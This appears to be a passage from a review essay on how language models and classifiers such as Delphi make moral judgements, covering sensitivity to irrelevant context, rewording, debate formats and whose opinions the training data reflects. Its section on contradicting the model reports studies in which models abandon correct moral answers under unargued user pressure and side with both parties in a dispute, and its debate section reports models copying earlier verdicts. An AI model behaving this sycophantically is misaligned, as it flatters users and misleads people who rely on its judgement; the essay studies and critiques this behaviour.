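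Some of the added phrases also supply a motive. One of the four templates begins "Out of", as in "out of compassion" or "out of anger". In the Path Model by Malle and colleagues, reasons are central to blame. A parent who cuts off a teenager's internet access out of love has a different reason from one who does it out of anger. Compassion raised the models' ratings more than any other positive emotion. Some of that increase may be a sensible response to a better motive, but the published averages don't separate the templates.

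An emotion is much closer to noise when its cause has nothing to do with the action, but it may still affect people's judgements. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), a paper on language models and human choice, reviews experiments in which disgust from an unrelated source made people condemn an action more strongly and unrelated anger made them assign more blame. It also notes that psychologists still debate the size and reliability of some of these effects.

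### A bad smell before the question

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested language models with unrelated material of this kind. They selected 30 short texts and 30 images from collections psychologists use to evoke emotions. A third were pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. The texts described experiences such as a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. The researchers left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from an ordinary duty.

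They measured the probability that a model gave to each answer, so a fall from 90% to 60% counts as a shift of 30 percentage points even though the model's final answer stays the same. This measure makes the models look less stable than a flip rate would, because a flip rate counts only changed verdicts.

The largest shift came from Gemma-3-4B on 500 situations from the Norm Bank, the dataset used to train Delphi. Adding an unpleasant text raised the average probability of "it's wrong" by 48 points compared with adding no text and by 53 points compared with adding a neutral one, so the unpleasantness itself clearly caused the increase.

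In another test, models chose between two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. Llama-3.2-3B's probability of making the clearly better choice was 30 percentage points lower after an unpleasant text than with no text. Compared with a neutral text, the unpleasant text lowered this probability by no more than 9 points in any model. At least 20 of Llama's 30 points must therefore have come from adding text of any kind.

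The models may also have misread this second task as a request to predict the user's behaviour. When Shaw and colleagues let Qwen3-4B reason before answering, it treated the earlier experience as a clue that the user might be in a bad mood, and considered what such a person would probably do. An accurate prediction could still favour the worse action. This explanation works less well for the Norm Bank, where the models judged what somebody else had done.

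On 250 stories from r/AmItheAsshole, the added texts shifted the probabilities by up to 28 points on average, but in no consistent direction. In the one test that used images, they had similar but weaker effects. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect, and it increased the effect for Gemma and Llama.

Three of the four models in the main experiments had only 3 or 4 billion parameters. The fourth, GPT-4.1, was consistently the least affected. Shaw and colleagues say they do not know whether the results apply to larger, more capable models.

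### Rewriting the whole story

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva made a wider range of changes to 2,939 stories posted to r/AmItheAsshole in early 2025. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write eleven new versions of each story, with three kinds of edits. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Point-of-view edits either kept the first person but removed the forum's language, or retold the events in the third person. Persuasive edits added a sentence such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

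Four models judged every version using the forum's five verdicts. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the model's most common verdict across three runs of the original story. The fifth column of the table shows how often those three runs did not all match, and the last two columns show the results of changing the instructions instead of the story.

| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasive edits | Repeat runs did not match | Explanation before verdict | Instructions moved |
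|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 30% | 21% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits, with a flip rate of 7.5%, had no more effect than running the same story again. But their noise figure is too high for this comparison, because it counts a story if any of three runs differed, while a flip depends on only one new verdict. If a model gives an unusual verdict one time in 20, three runs will fail to match about 14% of the time, but a single new run will differ from the usual verdict only 5% of the time. Surface edits therefore probably change a few verdicts. For GPT-4.1, the flip rate of 7.3% is well above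 even the inflated noise figure of 3.9%.

The effect of point of view is too large for noise to explain. Verdicts flipped for 27.3% of third-person versions and 21.3% of first-person ones. Verdicts that everybody or nobody was at fault also became more common.

The new narrator may not have caused all of this, because the question changed as well. The original stories came with the forum's codes and their definitions, while the rewritten versions came with differently worded questions and labels, such as whether "the main person" was at fault. Changing the instructions alone can flip a fifth of verdicts, as the last two columns of the table show. A fairer test would ask the same question about both versions.

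The rewriting may also have altered some facts. Two people checked 100 of the rewritten stories and agreed that the central conflict was intact in every one, but one of them noticed unintended changes in 19 stories and the other in 8. In one published third-person extract, the narrator's "ex" has become "their partner", which could matter because the dispute is over who should keep a gaming chair.

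A change of narrator can be relevant to a moral judgement even when the facts stay the same. The writer of a first-person post is a party to the dispute and may have left things out, so a careful reader might trust a neutral account more. A classifier that completely ignored who is telling the story would not necessarily be better.

### Protesting one's innocence

The persuasive edits had smaller effects, and some backfired. Adding a claim of innocence, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", raised the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. Adding that other people blamed the narrator raised it by 4.3 points.

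In one story, a man tries to talk his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models labelled nobody as at fault. The edited version replaces his closing question about whether he was wrong with a statement that he did nothing wrong. Three models then labelled him as at fault, and their explanations described him as paternalistic or judgemental.

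This edit adds a claim of innocence and also removes an expression of doubt. Gemini, which wrote these versions, was instructed to delete any sentence that contradicted the new one, so a narrator who had admitted to feeling bad about an argument would lose that admission. The models may have been responding to the missing regret, which would fit the effect of remorse in Saim and Jiang's experiment. Other people's opinions are also evidence of a sort. If everyone who knows a couple thinks one of them overreacted, they may have noticed something the story leaves out.

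Together, the three types of edit that should have helped the narrator moved 1,404 verdicts towards blaming the narrator and 938 away. Much of this imbalance is unsurprising, because most narrators were cleared before the edits and their verdicts could only move towards blame.

Verdicts that one person was solely at fault tended to be more stable than verdicts that everybody or nobody was. When a model gave different verdicts on repeat runs of the same story, its verdict was also more likely to change after an edit. Running a story several times is therefore an easy way to identify verdicts that depend on the wording, although some verdicts change after an edit even when the repeat runs agree.

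### Asking the question differently

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then kept the stories the same and changed how they asked for a verdict. In the standard version, the model gives its verdict and then explains it. In a second version, the model explains first. A third moves the instructions into the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions that come before the user's message.

On 100 unedited stories, each new way of asking changed about 23% of the standard verdicts. On 1,200 texts, most of them edited, these structured ways of asking agreed with each other only 67.6% of the time (kappa = 0.55). When the models gave their explanation before the verdict, they more often chose shared blame or no blame. Moving the instructions to the system prompt made the models more likely to put all the blame on one side.

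The researchers conclude that how the question is asked matters more than anything about how the story is presented, but the comparison is uneven. They chose the 1,200 texts to make each of the four main verdicts equally common, so half of the texts started with verdicts of shared blame or no blame, which change easily. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the most stable. The same change of instructions would probably alter fewer verdicts in an ordinary sample of stories.

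A fourth version gave the model only the story, with no question or list of verdicts. The share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of the replies contained no verdict. Ayad and Mitra also found that models give verdicts less often when the prompt doesn't require one. But another language model sorted these replies into the five verdicts, and it matched the two human checkers on only about half of a test sample. It also chose "no verdict" more than twice as often as they did, so the true fall in blame is probably smaller.

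Models that reason at length before answering were not much more consistent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and a version of Claude with extended thinking on the same 1,200 texts, and 19.4% of their verdicts flipped. The models often rechecked their conclusions, most often on the stories where their verdicts were least consistent. Difficult stories probably cause both the rechecking and the inconsistency.

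### Contradicting the model

Users can also disagree with a chatbot's verdict. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) studied whether models give in to such pressure only when they should. They placed a note before each question that recommended one of two answers. The strongest notes claimed, without giving reasons, that leading experts or nearly everyone who had answered supported that option. This simplifies real pushback, because the note comes before the question and does not reply to anything the model has written.

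Kim and Flanigan compared two kinds of change. A helpful note recommends the correct answer on a question that the model had got wrong, and a misleading note recommends the wrong answer on one that it had got right. Their measure is

A = share of wrong answers that helpful notes corrected / share of right answers that misleading notes overturned

A model that corrects its wrong answers at a much higher rate than it abandons its right ones has an A well above 1. On factual questions, GPT-4o corrected 20.9% of its wrong answers and abandoned 6.4% of its right ones, so its A was about 3.3. The average A for nine models was 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral ones. On the moral questions, they corrected 36.8% of their wrong answers and abandoned 37.1% of their right ones. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models respond to moral pressure regardless of its direction.

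The experiment cannot really support this conclusion, because the models answered only 50.3% of the moral questions correctly before they saw any note, and guessing between two options would give 50%. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the labels, helpful and misleading notes both contradict guesses. The model then has no basis for distinguishing them, so A will be close to 1 however the model treats moral advice.

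The low accuracy is also suspicious. The questions came from ETHICS, and Thomas and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 reached 96% on short scenarios from that dataset. Kim and Flanigan used a wider range of material, but GPT-4o's 48.6% suggests that their two-option format may have lost information the labels depended on. They repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models had given the same first answer, and A was still near 1. This removes questions on which the models disagree, but it can leave in questions whose labels no longer fit.

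A note with no argument overturned 68.2% of GPT-4o-mini's "correct" moral answers, 13.1% of GPT-4o's and 10.4% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Asking for one or two sentences of reasoning raised the average from 37.1% to 50.7%. Telling the models not to conform to outside opinion lowered it to 16.3%, but they then ignored helpful notes just as often. Kim and Flanigan tested no Claude or Gemini models, and the only OpenAI models they tested were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024.

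*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) also presents its effects as specific to moral reasoning, but acknowledges that this claim rests on only 17 factual questions, compared with 78 moral dilemmas. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses a more realistic exchange, in which researchers disagree with a model's judgement of an image. It counts every change of verdict as sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, so it also penalises models for correcting real mistakes.

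People also change their minds in response to arguments. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgement after reading counterarguments from a language model. These participants had arguments to consider, whereas the models in Kim and Flanigan's study were given only a claim about who agreed.

A model can be tested without a correct answer by giving it the same conflict as told by each side. The forum's verdict "not the asshole" means that the other party is to blame, so a model that gives this verdict to both parties contradicts itself and is responding mainly to who is telling the story. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats this contradiction as the clearest sign of excessive agreement with users, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applies the test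 to 1,591 pairs of stories. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite earlier work in which models sided with both parties in nearly half of such cases.

### Letting models debate

Developers sometimes have several models discuss a question, hoping to get a more reliable answer. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* tests this on the 1,000 stories that most divided forum members in a sample from early 2025. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated for up to four rounds. In the parallel format, the models answered at the same time and then saw each other's verdicts and explanations. In the sequential format, each model saw the answers of those before it.

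GPT-4.1 seemed more likely to adopt Claude's verdict in sequential debates than in parallel ones. In parallel debates, it changed its first verdict in 3.1% of cases, while Claude changed its own in 28.2%. The two agreed immediately on 66.1% of stories. In sequential debates, they agreed in the first round almost 90% of the time when Claude went first, but only about 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did.

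The researchers estimated how much a model's verdict depended on the other models' answers it had just read. Each earlier answer in the same round that gave a particular verdict multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing that verdict by 9.2, compared with 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude. If GPT-4.1 would otherwise choose a verdict 20% of the time, one earlier answer with that verdict raises the probability to about 70% (the odds rise from 0.25 to 2.3).

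When all three models debated in sequence, they reached a consensus on almost every story, even though people had strongly disagreed about these stories. The order in which the models responded influenced the consensus. This kind of agreement is poor evidence that a verdict is correct, since much of it comes from models copying earlier answers.

The instructions for the debate affected some verdicts before any model had seen another's answer. Gemini cleared the narrator and blamed the other party in about 27% of stories when it judged alone, and in about 51% when its instructions described a debate. GPT-4.1 and Claude changed much less.

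The researchers also tested DeepSeek-V3.2, which rarely changed its verdict and did not conform to earlier speakers, so these tendencies differ between models. They describe their three main models as already outdated, and they ran each debate only once.

### What newer models do

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) provides the best evidence on more recent models. Madur tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B on 100 scenarios. Each model gave both paraphrases in a pair the same yes-or-no verdict for at least nine of ten pairs. Turning on a model's reasoning mode changed 1% of verdicts for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. Repeating a question changed the verdict on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, so some of the changes from reasoning mode may be noise.

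These models look steadier than the ones in the earlier studies, but the test was easier. All five models gave the same verdict on 79 of the 100 scenarios without the reasoning mode, and choosing between two verdicts leaves less room for change than choosing among five verdicts. A score of nine out of ten pairs of paraphrases is also a very rough estimate, because the sample is so small. Madur wrote the scenarios without having other people check them.

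Paraphrases are closest to van Nuenen and Sachdeva's surface edits, which also had little effect on models from 2024 and 2025. The changes that had the largest effects included a new narrator and a different way of asking for the verdict. There seem to be no published results on how these larger changes affect the strongest models of late 2026.

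## Whose moral judgements the software learns

A classifier would reproduce the standards of particular people even if its verdicts never changed with the wording. The people who describe the actions, those who judge them, and those who supply the answers for testing the program are often three different groups.

### Bloggers, students, crowdworkers and commenters

The blog programs built by Rzepka and colleagues learned from about 60,000 users of one Japanese service, Ameba, or roughly one in 2,000 people in Japan. The collection averages about 5,800 sentences per blogger, but because the programs count sentences rather than bloggers, someone who posted every day for years has far more influence than someone who stopped after a month. The test answers came from only seven students in 2015 and three judges in 2016, so a program could describe Ameba's bloggers perfectly and still be marked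 wrong where it disagreed with those few people.

Delphi's training data came mainly from "educated, white crowdworkers in the US", according to Jiang and colleagues. Because the Norm Bank combines existing datasets, they had no direct access to these workers and could only collect the demographic details in the original papers. They also did not ask the age or gender of the workers who rated Delphi's answers, so nobody can check whether men and women, or older and younger people, would have given Delphi different scores.

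The developers' claims about the data became narrower over time. Talat and colleagues counted 16 uses of the word "diverse" in an early version of the Delphi paper but found no evidence that the workers differed much in background or moral outlook. A later preprint by Jiang and colleagues said the Norm Bank represented "people's morality and ethics". The 2025 version says only that it represents "particular participants' moral judgements", though it still describes one of Delphi's tasks as predicting whether "general society" agrees with a statement.

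Reddit's users influence Delphi too, because they wrote many of the stories that the crowdworkers judged. Three of the five datasets in the Norm Bank draw entirely or substantially on r/AmItheAsshole. For the classifiers that predict forum verdicts, Reddit users supply both the stories and the judgements. Talat and colleagues cite research showing that Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population. That finding is about Reddit as a whole, and the people who judge posts on r/AmItheAsshole may differ in age and gender.

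The sources of a language model's moral judgements are the hardest to trace. Countless unknown people wrote its training text, and developers then adjust the model using ratings from people they seldom describe in detail. Researchers can only infer whose judgements it learned by checking which groups of people its answers resemble.

### Which groups the labels match

Santy, Liang and colleagues made this comparison in *NLPositionality* (2023) for Delphi, GPT-4 and Social Chemistry 101, the dataset that supplies most of the Norm Bank. Three of the five researchers had also worked on Delphi. The team selected 300 situations from Social Chemistry 101, favouring ones likely to divide opinion, and posted them on LabintheWild, a website where volunteers take part in experiments to learn about themselves. There, 612 people gave 11,294 ratings of these situations. The researchers averaged each group's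 ratings for each situation and correlated the averages with the dataset's labels and the two models' answers.

| Where raters had lived longest | Ratings | Social Chemistry 101 | Delphi | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Confucian countries, such as China and Japan | 528 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
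| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Catholic Europe | 452 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| West and South Asia | 413 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Orthodox Europe | 426 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| African and Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that the datasets and models they studied agree most with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. The table supports this less clearly than it seems to, because people from Confucian countries matched the dataset and GPT-4 about as well as people from English-speaking countries did, and Delphi matched people from the Baltic countries best.

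The groups also differ greatly in size. English speakers' countries contributed about 28 ratings per situation and Latin America about one. One person's rating is erratic and an average of 28 is steady, so a small group will show a lower correlation even if its members hold the same views. A standard formula gives the highest correlation that an average of k ratings can be expected to reach:

ceiling = √(kα / (1 + (k − 1)α))

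Here α is the agreement between individual raters in the group, on a scale similar to kappa. For the English-speaking countries, k is about 28 and α is 0.51, so the ceiling is 0.98. For Latin America, k is about 1 and α is 0.33, so the ceiling is 0.57. Dividing each group's correlation with the dataset by its ceiling gives 0.77 for the English-speaking countries and 0.78 for Latin America, which removes the gap between them. The correction is rough, since it produces an impossible value above 1 for the African and Islamic countries, but it shows that sample size alone could explain much of the variation in the table.

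A comparison between larger groups is more convincing. Native English speakers' judgements had a correlation of 0.76 with the dataset, and everyone else's had 0.62. The same correction changes these to 0.77 and 0.68. The remaining difference may reflect different moral views, or the difficulty of judging short English phrases in a second language.

Individual answers show the gaps in Delphi's cultural knowledge more directly. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi correctly classified greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it classified eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

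### A political test

Americans disagree with each other too. Rystrøm (2023), in *Apolitical Intelligence?*, compared Delphi's answers on social issues with those of people on ISideWith, a website that recommends parties and candidates to voters. Rystrøm turned the site's questions into statements, such as "Hate speech should be protected under the First Amendment", and used GPT-3.5 to vary the wording. The study treats Delphi's output as a prediction of how many people would say yes:

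alignment = 1 − |share of the group that said yes − share predicted by Delphi|

Delphi's alignment was 0.11 higher with Democrats than with the site's users as a whole, and 0.14 lower with Republicans. Rystrøm also tested whether Delphi's answers were less confident on issues that divided people more, and found no relationship. Most of its answers were confident whether or not the subject was controversial.

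That confidence makes the political result harder to interpret. Suppose 60% of all users say yes to a question, including 85% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans (these figures are invented). A program that gives yes a probability of 100% will have an alignment of 0.60 with all users, 0.85 with Democrats and 0.35 with Republicans. It will look partisan even though it correctly predicted the majority's answer. The difference would average out over many questions only if the majority agreed with each party equally often.

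The audit therefore shows that Delphi's answers were closer to Democrats' opinions than to Republicans', but not that Delphi departed from majority opinion. The comparison group, people who sought out a political quiz, is also unlikely to represent the country, as Rystrøm acknowledges. Rystrøm suggests that the crowdworkers' age and sex might explain the lean, but did not test this.

### From Japanese blogs to hired annotators

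The Hokkaido group's later work used crowd workers instead of bloggers. *JETHICS* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2025) presents 77,896 Japanese examples from workers on CrowdWorks, a Japanese crowdsourcing site. One worker wrote each example and its label. Three or four others then decided by majority vote whether the label was appropriate, and the researchers discarded examples on which the vote was split.

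JCommonsenseMorality, the earlier dataset of acceptable and unacceptable actions, makes up about a quarter of JETHICS. The other parts follow the English ETHICS dataset. Their labels record whether a duty fits a role, whether an excuse justifies refusing a request, whether a reason justifies special treatment or a reward, whether a character trait describes an action, and which of two situations brings more well-being.

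Hired workers judge the action itself, so nobody has to guess whether "cried" refers to the thief or the victim, a problem the blog programs never overcame. But the blogs were appealing because they drew on so many people, and each label in JETHICS depends on four or five.

The workers agreed on some questions much more than others. Kappa was 0.78 for duties and for special treatment, 0.74 for commonsense morality and only 0.18 for well-being. Takeshita and Rzepka suggest that the workers relied on their own differing ideas of well-being. They argue that quality did not suffer, because they had removed the examples with significant disagreement. Removing these examples keeps the labels consistent, but it also removes the evidence that people disagreed. GPT-4o chose the expected answer for 93.4% of the remaining well-being questions, but this high score provides little information about the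 many comparisons on which people would differ.

GPT-4o also judged 94.3% of the commonsense examples correctly. It averaged 71.3% over the whole dataset and scored only 44.5% on character traits, but these figures are lower partly because the marking is stricter. In the character part, a model gets credit only if it answers all the questions about the same action correctly. The published score for guessing implies five questions per action. A model that answered each question correctly 85% of the time would get all five right for only about 44% of actions.

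Takeshita and Rzepka list six of GPT-4o's commonsense errors. Three involve local custom. In these, GPT-4o classified as acceptable actions that the Japanese workers considered unacceptable: singing the theme song of *Anpanman*, a children's cartoon, at the end of a tearful graduation ceremony; taking a child to a public bath to practise swimming kicks; and making a daughter a garlic stir-fry for lunch before a date. The other errors have little to do with Japan. For example, GPT-4o classified going shopping in midsummer without leaving a child in the car as unacceptable, probably because it failed to process the "without".

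A larger test suggests that custom does cause extra difficulty. *Extended Japanese Commonsense Morality Dataset with Masked Token and Label Enhancement* selects 244 sentences that require knowledge of Japanese life from the 3,992 test sentences in JCommonsenseMorality. In one, a losing baseball team takes home sand from the field, a respected tradition in high-school baseball. In another, a visitor brings a potted plant to a hospital patient, which is considered bad manners.

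| Model | All sentences | Japan-specific sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.8% | 83.6% |
| RoBERTa, trained on the original dataset | 85.0% | 77.3% |
| RoBERTa, trained on the extended dataset | 86.6% | 82.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo was about 10 percentage points less accurate on the Japan-specific sentences than on the other set. RoBERTa's accuracy also fell by nearly 8 points, even though it was trained on Japanese workers' labels, so the Japan-specific sentences are probably harder for any model. GPT-4 Turbo was still the most accurate model on both sets.

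The extended dataset is an odd way to reduce the influence of models trained mostly on English, because its makers used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an American company's model, to write and label the new sentences. These make up 17,209 of the 31,184 training sentences, more than half. The improvement on Japan-specific sentences may mean that GPT-3.5 Turbo was more accurate about Japanese customs than the dataset's makers expected, or simply that RoBERTa benefited from more training data.

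### Changing the annotators and the language separately

A model trained on Japanese data learns from both the Japanese language and Japanese people. Jinnai (2024), in *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?*, tried to separate the two influences. He took labels by Japanese workers from JCommonsenseMorality and labels by American, Canadian and British workers from ETHICS, then translated each set into the other language, which gave four training sets of 14,000 examples. The table shows how often three Japanese language models agreed with Japanese workers on test sentences after training on each set.

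| Training data | CALM2 | llm-jp | Swallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (three examples in the instructions) | 55.6% | 42.9% | 56.8% |
| Japanese workers, in Japanese | 78.4% | 75.8% | 78.1% |
| Japanese workers, translated into English | 67.7% | 70.3% | 76.3% |
| English-speaking workers, translated into Japanese | 49.1% | 63.2% | 75.5% |
| English-speaking workers, in English | 53.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |

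For all three models, Japanese judgements in English worked better than foreign judgements in Japanese, by 18.6 points for CALM2 but by less than one point for Swallow. Jinnai concludes that cultural differences may be harder for a model to bridge than linguistic ones.

The two sources also differ in more than culture. The translated Japanese sentences come from the same dataset as the test sentences, so they share subjects and a style of writing. Some of the benefit may come from training on similar questions. Swallow scored 78.8% on the English ETHICS test after training on Japanese labels and 66.1% after training on the English-speaking workers' own labels. A difference in culture would not predict that result, which suggests that similarity between training and test questions matters too.

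Jinnai then trained CALM2 more like an ordinary chatbot. He translated users' English requests into Japanese, had CALM2 write two replies to each, and used another model to choose the better reply. That model had been trained on people's ratings of messages that were about 40% English, 40% Spanish and 0.4% Japanese. CALM2's agreement with Japanese workers rose from 55.6% to 72.1%, although the training drew on hardly any Japanese opinion.

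This could mean that these cultures share much of their everyday morality. It could also mean that CALM2 became better at following instructions, since its original score was not far above guessing. Jinnai concludes that accuracy improved on both moral tests, but in his results it fell on ETHICS, from 75.4% to 61.2%. He suggests that CALM2 had become less fluent in English. If so, the ETHICS score depends on the model's English as well as its moral judgement.

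### From "most people judge it wrong" to "it is wrong"

Researchers differ on whether an accurate description of a whole society's moral judgements would also show what is right and wrong. Rzepka and Araki were willing to trust the majority of web authors. Takeshita and Rzepka are more cautious, writing that their labels do not necessarily show what is morally correct, and that even if a whole society's agreement settled such questions, three or four people could not establish it.

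Jiang and colleagues base Delphi on a "decision procedure" for ethics that the American philosopher John Rawls proposed in a 1951 paper. A philosopher would ask various people to judge many situations, state the patterns in their judgements as general principles and apply those principles to new cases. Rawls never carried out the procedure, but Jiang and colleagues see crowdsourcing and neural networks as a way to do so.

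The researchers claim two advantages for working upwards from examples. It reduces the influence of their own values, since they don't have to choose a set of rules. It also avoids the question of whether moral truths exist. Refining common judgements might lead towards such truths if they exist, much as science grew out of ordinary observation, and would still describe the morality that people share if they don't.

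But Delphi leaves out important parts of Rawls's procedure. Rawls wanted explicit principles that people could examine, while Delphi produces labels from 11 billion numbers. In his 1951 paper, he also counted only the considered judgements of competent people, who know the relevant facts, are willing to reason and can sympathise with everyone involved. Crowdworkers who write rules of thumb about a stranger's Reddit post may have these qualities, but the training data doesn't show whether they do.

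Rawls later argued that theory has to "work from both ends". In reflective equilibrium, as this method is called, people adjust their principles to fit their judgements, but also give up judgements that conflict with principles they have good reason to keep. Jiang and colleagues accept that crowdworkers share prejudices and that a purely bottom-up program will learn them. They present Delphi as the bottom-up half of the method and their hybrid system as an early attempt to add the other half.

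#### The ox and the majority

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, reject the idea that averaging opinions can produce ethics. They compare it with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was very close to the real weight. They consider it a category error to treat moral questions the same way, because there is no measurement to check the answers against, as there is for an ox's weight. They point to hostility towards Roma people, which is a majority view in some parts of Europe, and to past justifications of slavery. A program trained on the opinions of such a majority would reproduce its prejudice as a moral fact.

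To put this objection mathematically, suppose 101 people judge a question independently, and each has a 55% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 84% of the time, but only about 16% of the time if a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 45%. Recruiting more people helps when their errors are unrelated but makes a shared error more likely to win the vote, and counting the votes can't show which case applies.

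The examples show that a majority can be wrong, but its opinion can still be evidence. Almost everyone thinks it is cruel to torture a cat, which is a reason to doubt any moral theory that denies it. In reflective equilibrium, people treat common judgements as evidence but may later reject them. The inference from "most people judge it wrong" to "it is wrong" is stronger if the judges know the facts, have nothing to gain and have heard from the people their judgement affects. Delphi's training data does not record whether its judges met these conditions.

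#### The developers' reply

Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi doesn't take this step. In their preprint, they call their goal "strictly" descriptive and say that drawing conclusions about how people ought to act would need further arguments. In the 2025 version, they add that Delphi is not ready to serve as an authority on everyday decisions, and they leave it to theorists and society to decide whether a successor should give moral advice.

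The developers' own corrections make it hard to maintain that Delphi is "strictly descriptive". In their human-rights test, they counted any disagreement as bias, whatever the crowdworkers believed. This was sensible, but an accurate description of a prejudiced group has to include its prejudices. By removing them, the developers applied a moral standard from outside the data. They concede that researchers can't avoid all such choices, and "mostly descriptive, with some deliberate corrections" would be a fairer account of Delphi.

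They also answer the argument from disagreement. Citing Talat and colleagues, they describe critics who consider the whole project "a fool's errand" because morality is personal. They respond by pointing to similarities between moral systems in research on law, anthropology and psychology. These similarities give good reason to expect that a program can learn some widely shared norms, but they don't address the critics' main point. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's remark that a belief held by everyone in one age can seem absurd in the next, so a program could learn judgements that everyone now accepts and later generations find absurd.

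Talat and colleagues also worry that nobody can argue with a program. Societies change their moral views through debate, but no particular person is responsible for a verdict averaged from thousands of workers. The workers can answer for their own judgements, but they don't know what the model does with them. Talat and colleagues would prefer safety measures that involve no moral reasoning by the machine, such as seat belts. These work for many dangers, but a robot that praises people needs some standard of what deserves praise. The objection is easier to meet if a named organisation takes responsibility for that standard and people can challenge a verdict.

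### Votes, distributions, groups and experts

Developers still have to decide how to combine judgements that differ. A majority vote or an average gives a single label, but whoever recruits the annotators has a large influence on that label. In the study by Santy and colleagues, women gave "telling a woman what to do" an average rating of −1.33, which counts as "it's bad", while men gave it −0.38, which counts as "it's okay". If each annotator gave the average rating for their gender, nine men and one woman would average −0.48, and nine women and one man would average −1.24.

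Keeping the full distribution of people's judgements avoids hiding the minority view. "Most of the women and few of the men objected" is more informative than a single label, and it is plainly a statement about people's opinions. But if the sample contains only educated white Americans, the distribution still describes only their opinions. Language models also reproduce divided opinion badly when users ask them for a verdict, and a moderator must still decide whether to remove a post.

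Another option is to train a separate model for each group. Jiang and colleagues point out that researchers could change the source of the judgements to describe one country or the whole world, and say that society should decide which standard to apply. Jinnai's results suggest that 14,000 local labels can make a noticeable difference. However, people within a group also disagree. Among Santy and colleagues' raters, agreement between individuals was 0.51 within English-speaking countries and only 0.28 within Catholic Europe. A model of "Catholic European morality" would hide most of that disagreement and reproduce any prejudice the group's members share.

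Rystrøm favours a layered scheme that other researchers proposed in 2023. National law would set limits that nobody could change, the provider would choose a general outlook within them, and users would adjust the rest. The scheme makes the choice of values visible, although Rystrøm warns that personal settings could deepen political divisions.

Experts are most useful when a label has a technical definition. The two psychologists in Yu and colleagues' study agreed on most questions about responsibility and blame, and training probably helps people distinguish intention from foresight. Training helps less in deciding whether a child may practise swimming in a public bath, which regular bathers know more about than ethics professors do. Moral philosophers also disagree about basic principles, so the choice of experts can determine the answer. For JETHICS, researchers took the categories from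 ethical theory, and ordinary people supplied the examples and labels. Developers could get closer to Rawls's competent judges by giving ordinary people the full facts and the best opposing argument before asking for their verdict.

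## How such a classifier should be validated

Validation should check that a classifier has learned the judgements of the people its developer chose. The usual evidence is a single accuracy figure, but readers can take "90% accurate" to mean that the classifier reproduces a particular group's judgements, that it responds to an action's morally relevant features, or that its verdicts are correct. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

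It is easiest to test whether a classifier reproduces a group's moral judgements. Researchers ask a sample of the group about actions the classifier has not seen and compare their answers with its output. This requires no moral theory, but the result holds only for that group at that time. As Talat and colleagues point out, a model can at best imitate how the people who supplied its data judged at the time.

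A system can match a group's labels while responding to the wrong features. If every lie in a test is selfish, a program that condemns any sentence containing "lied" will judge every lie in the test correctly, but it will also condemn someone who lied to keep a surprise party secret. To detect this, researchers have to change one feature of a test sentence at a time. Refusing to give up a seat to a man on crutches should get a worse verdict than refusing a man with an umbrella, but swapping the umbrella for a newspaper should not change the verdict.

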